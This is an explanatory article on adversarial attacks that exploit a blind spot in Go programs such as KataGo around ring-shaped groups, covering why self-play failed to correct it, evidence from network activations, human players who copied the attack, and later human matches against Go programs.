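An average game yields about 600,000 altered positions, and searching each one with 800 visits would take far too long. The last two conditions imply that |*v*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)| is at least 0.4. Checking this takes one evaluation of the altered position by the program under test, because the examiner's value for the original is already known. The check removes more than 99% of the candidates. To fool KataGo's value network with two stones, the method needed on average 6,152 evaluations by that network and 68 examiner searches per game.

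The attack nearly always works against networks without search. It succeeded in all 99 games against KataGo's value network and in 92% of games against its policy network. With a search of 50 visits, adding two stones to positions from 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games changed the value enough to count as a success in 58% of the games and led to a losing move in 68%. The paper's abstract gives 58% as the rate for losing moves, but its detailed results give that figure for value changes. The two rates differ by only two games.

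Three amateur players reviewed 100 of the examples and agreed after a short look that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They also recognised every mistake by a network without search, but only 70% of those by a program with search, whose errors tended to be subtler. The method also works in NoGo, a related game in which captures are illegal. In 10 of 20 NoGo games, it found errors that a much weaker program could identify.

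It is unclear whether an opponent could exploit these errors. The altered positions imply that KataGo has just wasted a move, which Wang's team considers unrealistic. One of Lan's own findings supports this criticism. The attack on KataGo's policy often worked because the network gave too much weight to the most recent move in its input. When the researchers averaged its policy with the policy for the same stones played in a different order, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone and from 100% to 89% with two. Part of the effect therefore came from the unusual move history rather than the stones on the board. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic way to guide a program into these positions.

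The method also depends on the examiner being right. To reduce this risk, its creators make the examiner consider the best move from the original position, in case it overlooks that move in the altered one. But if the program and the examiner make the same mistake about both positions, the comparison won't reveal it. This would probably have happened with the cyclic weakness. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo in ten decisive positions from lost cyclic games, using 1,600 visits, twice the examiner's search. It preferred a losing move in all ten.

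A person can avoid this problem by building a position with an obvious answer. Michael Dennis, a member of Wang's team, built one for KataGo, and it inspired the whole project. Black can win by connecting a series of separate groups, and only has to join two groups whenever White plays between them. KataGo loses as Black 40% of the time. One wrong reply is enough to lose, so if Black had to reply correctly 20 times, a failure rate of 2.5% per reply would produce about this result. The test reveals a gap in the program's judgement, but the board looks nothing like a normal game, so the test doesn't show how to win from the opening.

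The most reliable reference is a proof. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used programs that prove whether a group can live. A neural network suggests which moves to examine first, but the search counts a line as won only when a group is safe however many moves the opponent makes in a row. The better of two solvers proved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known book by the champion Cho Chikun, with five minutes for each. For one problem, it proved that a second first move also works where the book allows only one, so even expert solutions aren't a perfect reference.

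The proofs exposed serious errors in the network's values. In one problem, Black can live by a rare technique called *ishinoshita*, in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones, then plays in the emptied space to capture stones in return. On a scale from −1 to +1, the network gave White 0.99 in one position of the solution and gave Black −0.61 in the next. Both values mean that White is winning, which contradicts the proof. In a similar problem, the network gave Black 0.99 after White's correct first move, and the search eventually lowered this to −0.95. Shih and colleagues suggest that such patterns may be too rare in the training data.

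The study tested a separate network, much smaller than KataGo's, with 5 blocks of layers and training on life-and-death problems. Search corrected that network's errors, so the study doesn't demonstrate a blind spot in KataGo. It is more useful as an example of how to test for one, because the solver it uses as a reference can't share the network's mistakes. However, the problems it tests are mostly confined to a small part of the board, and a ring that runs through several large fights would probably be too complex for such a solver.

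### Why ordinary play had not revealed the cyclic attack

Wu had noticed before the attack that KataGo sometimes misjudged cyclic groups, which are rings of stones, but that observation alone did not provide a reliable way to win. The attacker has to make a ring form, capture it before KataGo defends, and hold enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. A player who happened to capture one ring would have seen an odd mistake by a very strong program and had little reason to think they could provoke it every time.

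People who try to play good Go are also unlikely to make the necessary moves. In a game that Wang and colleagues analyse in detail, the adversary opens so poorly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passes 90% before move 10. An ordinary player in the adversary's position would expect to lose and might resign. The adversary was trained without that expectation, and its curriculum let it develop the plan against weak networks first. It then had about a million games to learn what worked against a victim that never adapted.

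Many people used KataGo to analyse games as well as to play against, which probably made the weakness harder to see. Someone who uses KataGo to evaluate a ring of stones in an unfinished game gets a confident but wrong answer, because the analysis comes from the same network that has the weakness. They will discover the error only if somebody plays the position out.

Self-play tends to discover simple exploits and train them away, so the easiest weaknesses had probably already disappeared. The hand-written strategies that beat KataGo's bare network had almost no success once the passing rule was in place. The plan that still worked was hard to find but much easier to copy, and after the game records became public, other people used it to beat KataGo and several other strong programs.

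## Why does the program misjudge a ring of stones, and why did self-play not correct it?

KataGo's network has probably learned a shortcut for judging whether a group is safe. The shortcut works for almost every group in normal games but fails for a large ring. Self-play didn't correct the error because both sides use the same network. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, the owner doesn't defend it, the opponent doesn't attack it, and the result seems to confirm the rating.

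### The course of a cyclic attack

In one game that Wang and colleagues follow in detail, the adversary played White against KataGo, which used 1,600 visits per move and had the rule against early passing. On move 20, White began to build a small group in one quarter of the board, which by normal standards was dead. Elsewhere White played close to the edge, mostly on the second and third lines, so KataGo dominated the centre. The team suspects that this helped White later, because KataGo was so strong in the centre that it ignored many of White's moves there.

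From move 74, White used the "dead" stones to set up an encirclement. KataGo formed a chain around them that connected back to itself, and White surrounded this ring from the outside over more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring, and would then have won by a huge margin. After that move the ring could not be saved, but play continued for another 109 moves.

A human player could stop the attack in several ways. Capturing the inner group frees the points its stones occupied, which gives the ring more liberties and room to make eyes. The player could also connect the ring to a safe group or capture some of the stones that surround it. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who had played for only a few months might find a saving move. In TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI*, Kellin Pelrine said of the encirclement, "As a human, it would be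 quite easy to spot."

One of Pelrine's own games, against KataGo with 100,000 visits, went through the same stages. He had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95, he had arranged the surrounding stones so that KataGo's best move was to complete the ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and by move 210 the ring could no longer avoid capture and KataGo resigned. Completing a ring can therefore be the right move, and the mistake is to leave it undefended afterwards.

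KataGo sometimes survives the attack, but not necessarily because it recognises the danger. Wang's team examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in every one the adversary had set up a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but it played elsewhere and KataGo saved the stones. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. Most of these moves were also ordinary ways to finish a game with a large lead.

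### KataGo's estimates during the attack

KataGo's estimate of its winning chances usually stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often only one move before the capture and sometimes even later. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's home page, the estimate can stay high many moves after KataGo's loss has become irreversible.

Wang and colleagues measured these errors with the cross-entropy, a penalty for wrong predictions. If KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at *p* and then loses, the penalty is

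$$-\ln(1-p)$$

The penalty is 0.69 for an estimate of 50% and 4.6 for an estimate of 99% that turns out to be wrong, so it is much larger for confident errors. In the games that the adversary won, the average penalty was far above its level in ordinary self-play for most of the game. It came close to that level only 40 to 50 moves before the end.

KataGo's estimate can fluctuate before it collapses. In one randomly chosen game, it swung up and down between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, before settling on certain defeat. The estimates from the adversary's own value network changed much more slowly and were less confident. Its training games had included many captured rings, which probably explains part of the difference.

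KataGo may be too pessimistic about some rings as well as too optimistic about others. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a discussion on an online Go server's forum, one player noticed that KataGo also failed to kill the adversary's ring-shaped group. It started a complicated ko or played elsewhere when it could have captured the stones. Another participant replied that errors in both directions are normal when a network hasn't learned a concept, and compared rings with ladders. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it on every move. Programs trained only by self-play sometimes ran from ladders they couldn't escape, and sometimes started ladders that didn't work. These observations come from a few games, but they suggest that KataGo has no reliable way of evaluating rings, which is a broader problem than overconfidence about its own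 stones.

### David Wu's hypothesis

Wu thinks the network counts the same liberties more than once. Each convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring points, so the network could count a group's liberties by passing partial totals from stone to stone. For example, if a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a total of three from further east through its eastern neighbour, it passes a total of four to its western neighbour.

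Let *e(x)* be the number of liberties next to stone *x*, and let *m* be the total that one stone passes to the next. The rule is roughly

$$m_{x\to y} = e(x) + \sum_{z\ne y} m_{z\to x}$$

where *z* runs over the other stones of the group that touch *x*. In a row of stones, or a group that branches like a tree, every path ends somewhere. A stone at the end has no further neighbours to report, so the count starts there and includes each liberty once. In a ring the path never ends. If a ring has two liberties and the message has gone round once, the stone where it started receives its own total plus two, and it passes this on as if the liberties were new. The equation would then require *m* = *m* + 2, which has no solution, so the total grows for as long as there are layers to carry it.

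A toy calculation illustrates the hypothesis, but it doesn't use measurements from KataGo. In it, 16 stones have two liberties in total, and each liberty touches only one stone. A single message travels in one direction, moving one stone per layer.

| Layers | Apparent liberties of a row | Apparent liberties of a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 32 | 2 | 4 |
| 48 | 2 | 6 |

In a capturing race against an enemy group with three liberties, none of them shared, a ring with two liberties loses even if its owner moves first, whereas a ring with four would win even if the enemy moved first. One extra circuit of the message, which makes the program count two liberties as four, is therefore enough to make it judge a dead ring safe.

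KataGo's actual error can't be quite this simple, because its input already marks groups that have one, two or three liberties. The miscount would have to involve larger numbers of liberties, or eyes. In *Ars Technica article about go*, a thread on a Go players' forum, Wu describes a version that involves both. The network in effect adds up liberties and eyes along the group in every direction, so on a ring it counts the same ones two, three or four times. Counting a single eye twice would be especially misleading, since a second eye would make the group alive. This could explain estimates above 99%, although Wu doesn't make that argument.

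A correct method would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted, or which part of the ring a message came from. That would take up more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write a procedure to explore a graph and forget to record which points it has visited. The procedure works on trees, which have no loops, but fails when it reaches a loop. KataGo has no trouble with small loops, such as the ring of stones around a one-point eye, because they are common and a few layers are enough to take in the whole shape.

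Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of normal games contain a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. Many of these rings are also alive, so the faulty count gives the right answer by chance. One such shape, which Go players call a two-headed dragon, has two false eyes. False eyes normally don't keep a group alive because the opponent can capture some of the stones around them. This group survives because those stones also connect the long way round the ring.

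Wu says he is more than 70% confident that the misjudgement broadly comes from a convolutional network's local processing combined with a shortage of examples, even if some details are wrong. His best evidence comes from edited positions. When he breaks the ring but keeps the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement often disappears. It doesn't seem to matter whether most of the ring's liberties are inside or outside. KataGo also solves other life-and-death problems with liberties inside a group, so the closed loop seems to cause the difficulty.

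The cyclic adversary's early games suggest that KataGo's trouble with liberties extends beyond rings. Wang and colleagues reviewed games from different stages of the adversary's training. About 40% of the way through, it was already winning consistently against KataGo without search, usually without targeting a ring. Instead, it lured KataGo into building a large group with few liberties and surrounded the group with single stones that KataGo could capture. KataGo often lost the group by filling one of the group's last two liberties to connect two parts of it. The adversary began to rely mainly on rings about halfway through its training. Double counting around a loop can't explain those wins without a ring, so it is at most one of several faults in how KataGo judges large groups.

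Two other findings count against the part of the hypothesis that attributes the error to local processing. In a comment on their article *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, members of Wang's team report that training convolutional networks whose layers combined information from a larger area didn't reduce the problem. They consider this weak evidence. Such a network may still tend to learn local rules, and they had trained it on KataGo's old self-play games, which would contain the same shortage of dangerous rings. Transformer networks, which can relate distant points directly, make the same error, so convolution can't be the only cause. The more general part of the hypothesis could still be true, because any network may learn a rule that takes little computation and is right in more than 99.9% of its training games.

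### Where the error appears inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the error in the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes for a particular position. The 40-block KataGo network produces 256 grids, called channels, at each of its main layers, each with one number per point on the board.

The team prepared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and the other with a broken or unfinished one. They changed the colour of one stone or two adjacent stones, or moved a stone by one point. One pair was built by hand, another came from a game a team member had played against KataGo, and a third was adapted from one of the adversary's games. The changes did not affect the best move or the safety of any group, and they changed the score by at most a point. In the first two pairs the ring was dead in both positions, yet many versions of KataGo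 evaluated the two positions very differently.

At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board between the position with a ring and the one without, most clearly two that the team labelled M4 and K15. Earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The same channels stood out when the team gave one ring position to both the network they had attacked and a later one whose training had included ring positions. In the third pair, where the ring was safe with or without the loop, the channels still differed, but less. As a control, the team changed a stone in a position whose ring was already broken, and the two channels showed nothing unusual.

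These results connect the channels with rings, but they don't prove that the channels cause the error. If an earlier layer had already encoded the ring as safe, every later channel that used this result would change too. A comparison of nine networks from different dates supports this possibility. The retrained networks began to differ from the attacked one after about layer 11, and the difference was pronounced from around layer 16, especially at layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues therefore say that layer 26 may be where the error is most visible rather than where it starts.

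To test causation, researchers could change the activations directly. If replacing the values in M4 and K15 with those from the unbroken chain's counterpart corrected KataGo's evaluation, that would show the channels are at least part of the path that leads to the error. Wu's hypothesis would need a further test, since the study didn't establish that any channel contains a count of liberties. Researchers could vary a ring's size and number of liberties and check whether any channel's activation grows as repeated counting predicts.

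### Why self-play confirms the error

The value network learns from the results of self-play games. For the squared-error loss in AlphaZero's training, the best possible estimate for a position *s* is the average result of the games that pass through it,

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[z \mid s\right]$$

where both sides play as the program currently plays. This is not the same as the result under perfect play. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Black has a ring that White could capture by force, but White finds the capture in only 2 of every 100 self-play games and Black wins the rest. The best estimate of Black's winning chance is then 98%. That is accurate for self-play and badly wrong against an opponent who knows the attack.

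The policy network makes White less likely to find the capture. Until the capture is very close, the value network rates the attack as pointless, so the search rarely explores it. The policy network is trained to imitate the search, so it learns to give the attack a low probability, and the next games contain even fewer attacks on rings. Black doesn't learn to defend either, because a defensive move uses up a turn and almost never changes the result.

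Random noise in self-play can break such a pattern when a single unexpected move reveals the error. But a cyclic attack requires a long series of moves that all seem useless. If the attack needed only five moves, and the program chose each with a probability of 10%, the program would play all five in one game out of 100,000. This may be why self-play corrects weaknesses to simple tricks much more reliably than weaknesses to long plans.

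The rarity of rings makes the problem worse but probably doesn't fully explain it. At Wu's upper limit of 0.1%, 57,000 of the 57 million games used to train the attacked network would have contained a large, vulnerable ring. That is a considerable number, but most of those games would have ended with the ring still on the board and a win recorded for its owner, so few would have shown what happens when someone attacks the ring. However, Wu thinks the true share was much lower than 0.1%. When the KataGo project began to start a few tenths of a per cent of its self-play games from positions with rings, the network's evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months, which suggests that it previously had too few to learn from.

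Self-play may also have removed some accidental protection. Wang and colleagues found that one early KataGo network became harder to beat as the adversary specialised in the newest one. When the early network was far ahead, it made many straightforward defensive moves. Most were unnecessary, but some happened to save the threatened group. The researchers think this explains the result, rather than a better understanding of the traps. Later networks make fewer unnecessary defensive moves, which normally makes them stronger but leaves them more exposed when they misjudge which groups need defending.

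Tseng and colleagues also consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only faces an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may explore too little and settle on a method of judging groups that fails on rings. They reached this view partly by elimination, after finding the weakness in networks of different designs, and they don't rule out a more general weakness of deep learning. The underlying difficulty, which *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes in general terms, is that nobody can know during self-play which opponent the program will eventually face.

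Wu's hypothesis and the self-play explanation could both be true. The first is about why the network tends to learn one particular wrong rule, and the second is about why millions of games didn't replace it with a better one.

### Do loops disappear as players get stronger?

There was a theoretical reason to expect self-play to have fewer such problems at KataGo's level. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that loops become rarer as play nears the highest level. They reasoned that players of medium strength have many styles that beat one another, whereas skill matters more than style among the strongest players.

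"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the top is very wide in the middle, meaning that strategies of intermediate skill can form very long loops. Go has a loop of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. The proof uses an artificial construction in which each player first places stones only on one half of the board, and the order of the moves encodes the player's strategy. Once both players have identified each other's strategy, they look up the winner in a fixed table, and the other player loses on purpose, for instance by resigning. Such strategies would be very weak against a normal player, so the proof doesn't establish whether strong strategies form loops.

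The evidence that loops become rarer towards the top comes from experiments in which Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 programs for each of several games and matched them against each other. The programs differed in the amount of search and the random numbers they used. The games that people play all produced the expected shape. But the Go programs played on a board of 3 by 3 points, which has no room for a ring around an enemy group, and none of the programs in any game had been trained to exploit another.

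Later studies found the same shape in games between people. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted loops of three in records from two chess servers, and *JiangJun* (2023) analysed more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. These records are good evidence about ordinary players, but they contain no specialist like the adversary.

The cyclic adversary conflicts with the simplest version of the theory, in which strategies belong to layers and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. The loop of the adversary, KataGo and the novice fits this rule only if all three are in the same layer, but then a strategy's layer would indicate very little about its strength, since KataGo and a beginner would share one.

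Czarnecki and colleagues don't claim that real games have such neat layers. They also define a looser grouping, in which one group of strategies is better than another as a whole, although individual members may lose. The adversary's results are consistent with that version. The spinning top may also be as narrow at its upper tip as they suggest, with KataGo still far below it, at a level where loops remain common.

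They also warn in their article that training a program to beat a chosen set of opponents may produce a strategy that is highly exploitable by others, which fits KataGo well. They mention human players who found exploits against the Dota 2 program OpenAI Five, and conclude that loops may affect learning programs more than they affect people. The expectation that KataGo would be mostly free of loops therefore went beyond their evidence.

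### What the convergence proofs assume

Mathematicians have proved that certain idealised forms of self-play approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. The classic method, fictitious play, dates from 1951. In every round, each player works out a best response to the average of the opponent's play so far.

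A blind spot about rings couldn't last under this method, because the opponent's best response would exploit it until the player adapted. KataGo searches for improvements close to the way it already plays rather than calculating best responses, and it evaluates them with the same value network that misjudges the ring. The proof doesn't apply to KataGo because it can keep overlooking the best response.

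More recent proofs cover methods that learn from a limited number of games. *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) deals with games small enough to treat each position separately. According to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020), much of the earlier work had assumed that the learner could easily reach every position. Without that assumption, exploration becomes essential. Exploration matters in Go because a dangerous ring appears only if one player builds it and the other surrounds it.

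The number of games these methods need grows in proportion to the number of states. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) gives one of the lower requirements,

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{H^3SAB}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

where *H* is the length of a game, *S* the number of states, *A* and *B* are the numbers of moves available to the two players, and *ε* is the remaining distance from equilibrium. The symbol *Õ* means that the formula leaves out constants and slowly growing factors. Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> positions, so the guarantee would require more than 10<sup>172</sup> games. The attacked version of KataGo had trained on fewer than 10<sup>8</sup>. A cleverer method of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the formula is already close to the theoretical minimum for learning each state separately.

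KataGo can learn from so few games because its network applies what it learns in one position to many similar ones. The proofs leave out this step, which can also spread a faulty rule for counting liberties to rings that the program has never had to defend.

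## Does a weakness that wins one game win the next one?

A weakness that wins one game also wins the next if it covers a whole class of positions, the opponent knows how to create one, and the network isn't trained further. The cyclic attack meets these conditions. It has beaten KataGo in game after game, and people who copied it by hand have also beaten several other programs. A win that depends on one exact sequence of moves is harder to repeat, because KataGo doesn't always choose the same move in the same position. A single victory over a Go program is therefore weak evidence that the program has a blind spot.

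### What changes from one game to the next

A frozen network returns the same policy and value whenever it receives the same board, recent moves and rules, even after a loss. An opponent who recreates a position whose value the network misjudged will therefore get the same misjudgement again. Wang and colleagues point out that people who play a bot many times on a Go server are in a sense running an attack on it, since they can adjust their strategy and the bot can't.

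KataGo's moves still vary, for several reasons. One is the symmetry of the board. A Go position has eight orientations, counting rotations and reflections, and all of them are equally good for the player to move. The network has learned this only approximately, so it gives slightly different probabilities for each orientation. At the root of the search, KataGo picks a random set *S* of orientations and averages the results:

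$$\mathbf{p}_{\text{root}}(s) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{g\in S} g^{-1}\,\mathbf{p}(g\,s)$$

Here *g* turns or mirrors the board, and *g*<sup>−1</sup> maps the resulting probabilities back to the original orientation. A different random set of orientations gives slightly different probabilities, which can lead the search towards a different move. The variation disappears only if KataGo uses all eight orientations every time.

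Chance can also enter when the search is over. KataGo normally plays the move with the most visits, but its settings allow it to draw the move at random, with a probability proportional to

$$N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$$

where *N(s,a)* is the number of visits to move *a* and *τ* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose one move has 80 visits and another has 20. At a temperature of 1, KataGo plays the first move 80% of the time. At 0.5 the odds become 80² to 20², or 16 to 1, so it plays the first move 94% of the time. At 0.2 the figure is 99.9%.

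Parallel search adds more variation. A program that uses several threads works on several visits at once, and small timing differences determine which finishes first. Each finished visit changes the averages and counts that guide later ones, so two searches of the same position can build different trees. Wang and colleagues used a single thread in most of their tests, but they used 10 threads when KataGo had a million visits per move and 1,024 threads when it had ten million, because the games would otherwise have taken too long.

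Finally, a match organiser can randomise the opening, for example by starting each game from a different position a few moves in.

All this makes it difficult to win by replaying an old game. Suppose an attacker has the record of a game in which KataGo made 100 moves and lost, and KataGo has a 98% chance of repeating each of those moves. The whole game will recur 13% of the time. If the chance per move is 95%, it will recur in about one attempt in 170. If the organiser randomises the opening, the record may be useless from the start.

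An attacker who aims for a class of positions doesn't need KataGo to play the same moves in every game. If KataGo plays an unexpected move, the attacker can build the ring in another part of the board or around a group of a different shape. Rotating the position still leaves a ring, and a search with different timing still uses the same value network to judge it. Wang and colleagues tried the cyclic adversary on boards from 7 by 7 upwards, against KataGo with 8,192 visits per move. It set up rings and won games on boards of 12 by 12 and larger, but did neither on smaller boards, probably because they lack room for a ring, a surrounding chain and some territory elsewhere.

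### How often the adversary wins

Against KataGo with the passing rule and no search, the cyclic adversary won 1,048 games out of 1,048. If its true chance of winning a game is *w*, the chance of winning *n* games in a row is *w<sup>n</sup>*. For 1,048 games, this falls below 2.5% unless

$$w \ge 0.025^{1/1048} \approx 0.996$$

so the adversary's true win rate in these conditions is very probably above 99.6%. It also won all 1,000 games against KataGo without the passing rule. KataGo's win rate improves with deeper search, but the adversary still wins most games at settings far above human strength.

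The adversary's perfect record could in principle come from a few lines that KataGo follows nearly every time, especially when it plays without search. Human wins with the same strategy are better evidence that it exploits a class of positions, because people can't reproduce a program's games move for move and have to understand the idea instead.

### People who copied the attack

Without any help from a computer, Kellin Pelrine won 14 of his 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a custom version of KataGo ranked 9 dan. According to *Human games*, he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. So the bot misjudged the ring in all 15 games.

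In one of Pelrine's wins, the trap developed slowly. He had the frame of the ring in place by move 41 and had loosely surrounded the ring by move 133. By move 189 the ring could no longer avoid capture, although it still had several liberties. The bot resigned only after he captured it, almost 40 moves later.

Pelrine also gave the bot handicaps of three, five and nine stones, and won every time. The nine-stone game is particularly good evidence that the weakness recurs, because the extra stones change the opening far more than a few random moves would. A memorised sequence would have been no use, and Pelrine had to adapt his plan to a position in which he was losing badly. The extra stones also made the plan a little harder, since the bot's stones surrounded his inner group from the start. By move 141 he had encircled those surrounding stones, but the encirclement had many gaps, and the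 bot could easily have made its stones safe or captured some of his. It did neither and had resigned by move 227.

The weakness also appeared in networks that the adversary hadn't trained against. When Pelrine beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move, it was using a newer 18-block network that Wu had trained for a tournament, which was probably at least as strong as the one the adversary had trained against. Pelrine also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and he beat it in a game at 100,000 visits. In that game, Leela Zero could still have saved its ring at move 156 by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it didn't, and it had lost the ring by move 199.

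Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent. Tseng and colleagues add Golaxy, another Chinese program. The attack therefore probably doesn't depend on a special talent of Pelrine's. These reports include no win rates, so they show that the weakness exists in those programs but not how reliably a person can exploit it. FineArt and Golaxy are closed-source, so a person can learn the attack against an open program and then use it on one whose network outsiders can't examine.

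Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could still replicate attacks by hand against KataGo networks after the developers had trained them on ring positions, and also against a network with a different architecture. These attacks were based on new adversaries that still captured rings, but in different ways. One built a large, oblong ring, and another tended to make small inner groups on a crowded board. A person who can beat one of these variants can almost certainly beat the others. The networks didn't generalise in the same way, so a defence can stop one version of an attack while a slightly different version keeps winning.

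### Using the same adversary against other programs

Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without retraining it. They gave Leela Zero up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against KataGo with 128 visits, which the team considers enough to make KataGo superhuman. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

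These rates are low, but the best human players would win almost no games in the same conditions, and the adversary normally loses to amateurs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so it planned for the wrong move whenever Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo played something else.

The table compares these results with Pelrine's. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each win rate, assuming the games were independent.

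| Attacker | Opponent | Visits per move | Wins | Compatible win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic adversary | KataGo with passing rule | no search | 1,048 of 1,048 | 99.6–100% |
| Pelrine | JBXKata005 | not given | 14 of 15 | 68–100% |
| Pelrine | Leela Zero | 4,096 | 6 of 9 | 30–93% |
| Cyclic adversary | Leela Zero | 40,000 | 8 of 132 | 3–12% |
| Cyclic adversary | ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 5 of 142 | 1–8% |

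The ranges for Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo overlap, so the results don't show that either is more vulnerable. Pelrine did much better against Leela Zero than the adversary did. Search may explain part of the difference, since Leela Zero had about ten times as many visits against the adversary. But Pelrine could also respond to the moves Leela Zero played, and his win at 100,000 visits shows that deeper search didn't make it safe. The adversary's 6.1% therefore measures how well one attacker does against an unfamiliar opponent, and it probably understates how much of the weakness the two programs share.

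Tseng and colleagues found a similar effect with a program they trained themselves, using a different architecture and no games from KataGo. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original cyclic adversary.

### Using it against other versions of KataGo

An adversary can also fail against an older version of the program it trained on. The cyclic adversary did well against a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through the program's training, but badly against a very small network from much earlier, the first opponent in the adversary's curriculum. The adversary had learned to beat that small network early in its own training, but what it learned then didn't work against the later networks. Wang and colleagues take these results to suggest that different versions of KataGo have their own weaknesses.

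The pass adversary became specialised in the same way. As its training continued, it kept winning nearly every game against the newest network, but its win rate against an older network, from a quarter of the way through training, fell to about 22%. The team also trained one adversary against each of these two networks and tested both adversaries on both networks. Each did better against the network it had trained on, whatever the number of visits. The adversary trained on the newest network therefore did worse against the older network, even though that network is the weaker player.

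General strength is thus a poor guide to which network a particular adversary will beat. An ordinary update can also stop an attack even if the developers did nothing to address the underlying weakness. The attack is most reliable against the exact weights the attacker has practised on, and a program that kept learning during a match would take away that advantage.

### Lee Sedol's win in 2016

In March 2016, the South Korean professional Lee Sedol played five games against DeepMind's AlphaGo without a handicap. He lost the first three, won the fourth and lost the fifth. The turning point of the fourth game was his 78th move, a stone wedged between AlphaGo's stones in the centre, which AlphaGo answered badly.

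Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was on move 79. Its value network still put its winning chance at around 70% then, and the estimate plunged only at about move 87. This looks like a smaller version of a cyclic attack, in which KataGo's estimate of its winning chance stays high after it has made the decisive mistake. The delay suggests that AlphaGo's evaluation was badly wrong for this position, and perhaps for others like it.

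However, Lee never showed that he could create such a position again. DeepMind had frozen AlphaGo for the match, so it played game 5 with the same weights that had failed in game 4. Lee could have exploited the failure again if he had known what kind of position caused it and how to reach one. He played the other colour in game 5, so he couldn't simply replay game 4, and he lost. The loss doesn't prove that AlphaGo had no blind spot, because game 5 may not have contained a similar position.

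A proper test would have given the same network many positions like the one at move 78 and counted how often it went wrong. Outsiders couldn't do this because DeepMind never released AlphaGo, and the company's later versions had new weights. Lee's one win in five games is compatible with a true win rate of about 1% to 72%. He may have found a blind spot, but there is no evidence that he or anyone else could exploit it repeatedly.

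### Shin Jin-seo's match in 2026

Ten years later, in July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He chose to take a handicap of two stones, worth about 18 points, saying that people can't beat a program in an even game but that three stones would give him the advantage. He had five hours for each game. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), wasn't allowed to compute while Shin was thinking.

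The Korea Times reports that Shin had studied KataGo for months. Accounts of his practice games differ. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, he says that at first he couldn't win a single game with two stones against a program of similar strength, but began to win more as he prepared. According to IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, he said he had never beaten such a program in practice. Before the match, he put his chance of winning at less than 10% in a game full of fighting and 60 to 70% if he could reach the endgame. He planned to avoid fights and protect the 18 points rather than set a trap.

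Shin Jin-seo lost the first game to KataGo on 17 July. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of Shin's corner stones. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but he said it made a month of preparation useless. With move 103 he tried to split two of KataGo's groups, and the estimated winning chances turned in KataGo's favour for the first time. KataGo then captured five of his stones in the lower right corner, and he resigned after 245 moves.

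In the second game, two days later, KataGo began in the same corner, but Shin replied differently. He steered the game into a known sequence of more than 50 moves that settled about a quarter of the board within minutes. IBTimes Australia calls this sequence the "AlphaGo joseki" (a joseki is a standard corner sequence). Yangcheng Evening News identifies it as Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, the opening in which Go programs used to make mistakes.

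Even if the second name is right, Shin may not have been exploiting an old weakness. KataGo's training has included many games that start from unusual positions, and Tseng and colleagues mention the Flying Dagger as an example of what this was meant to improve. The reports also give a simpler reason for his choice, which is that with a quarter of the board settled, KataGo had less room to make up its deficit. Shin then started a fight in the centre, which he had promised to avoid. His move 102 cut KataGo's large group in two. Korea JoongAng Daily credits that move with securing his advantage, and he won by 4.5 points.

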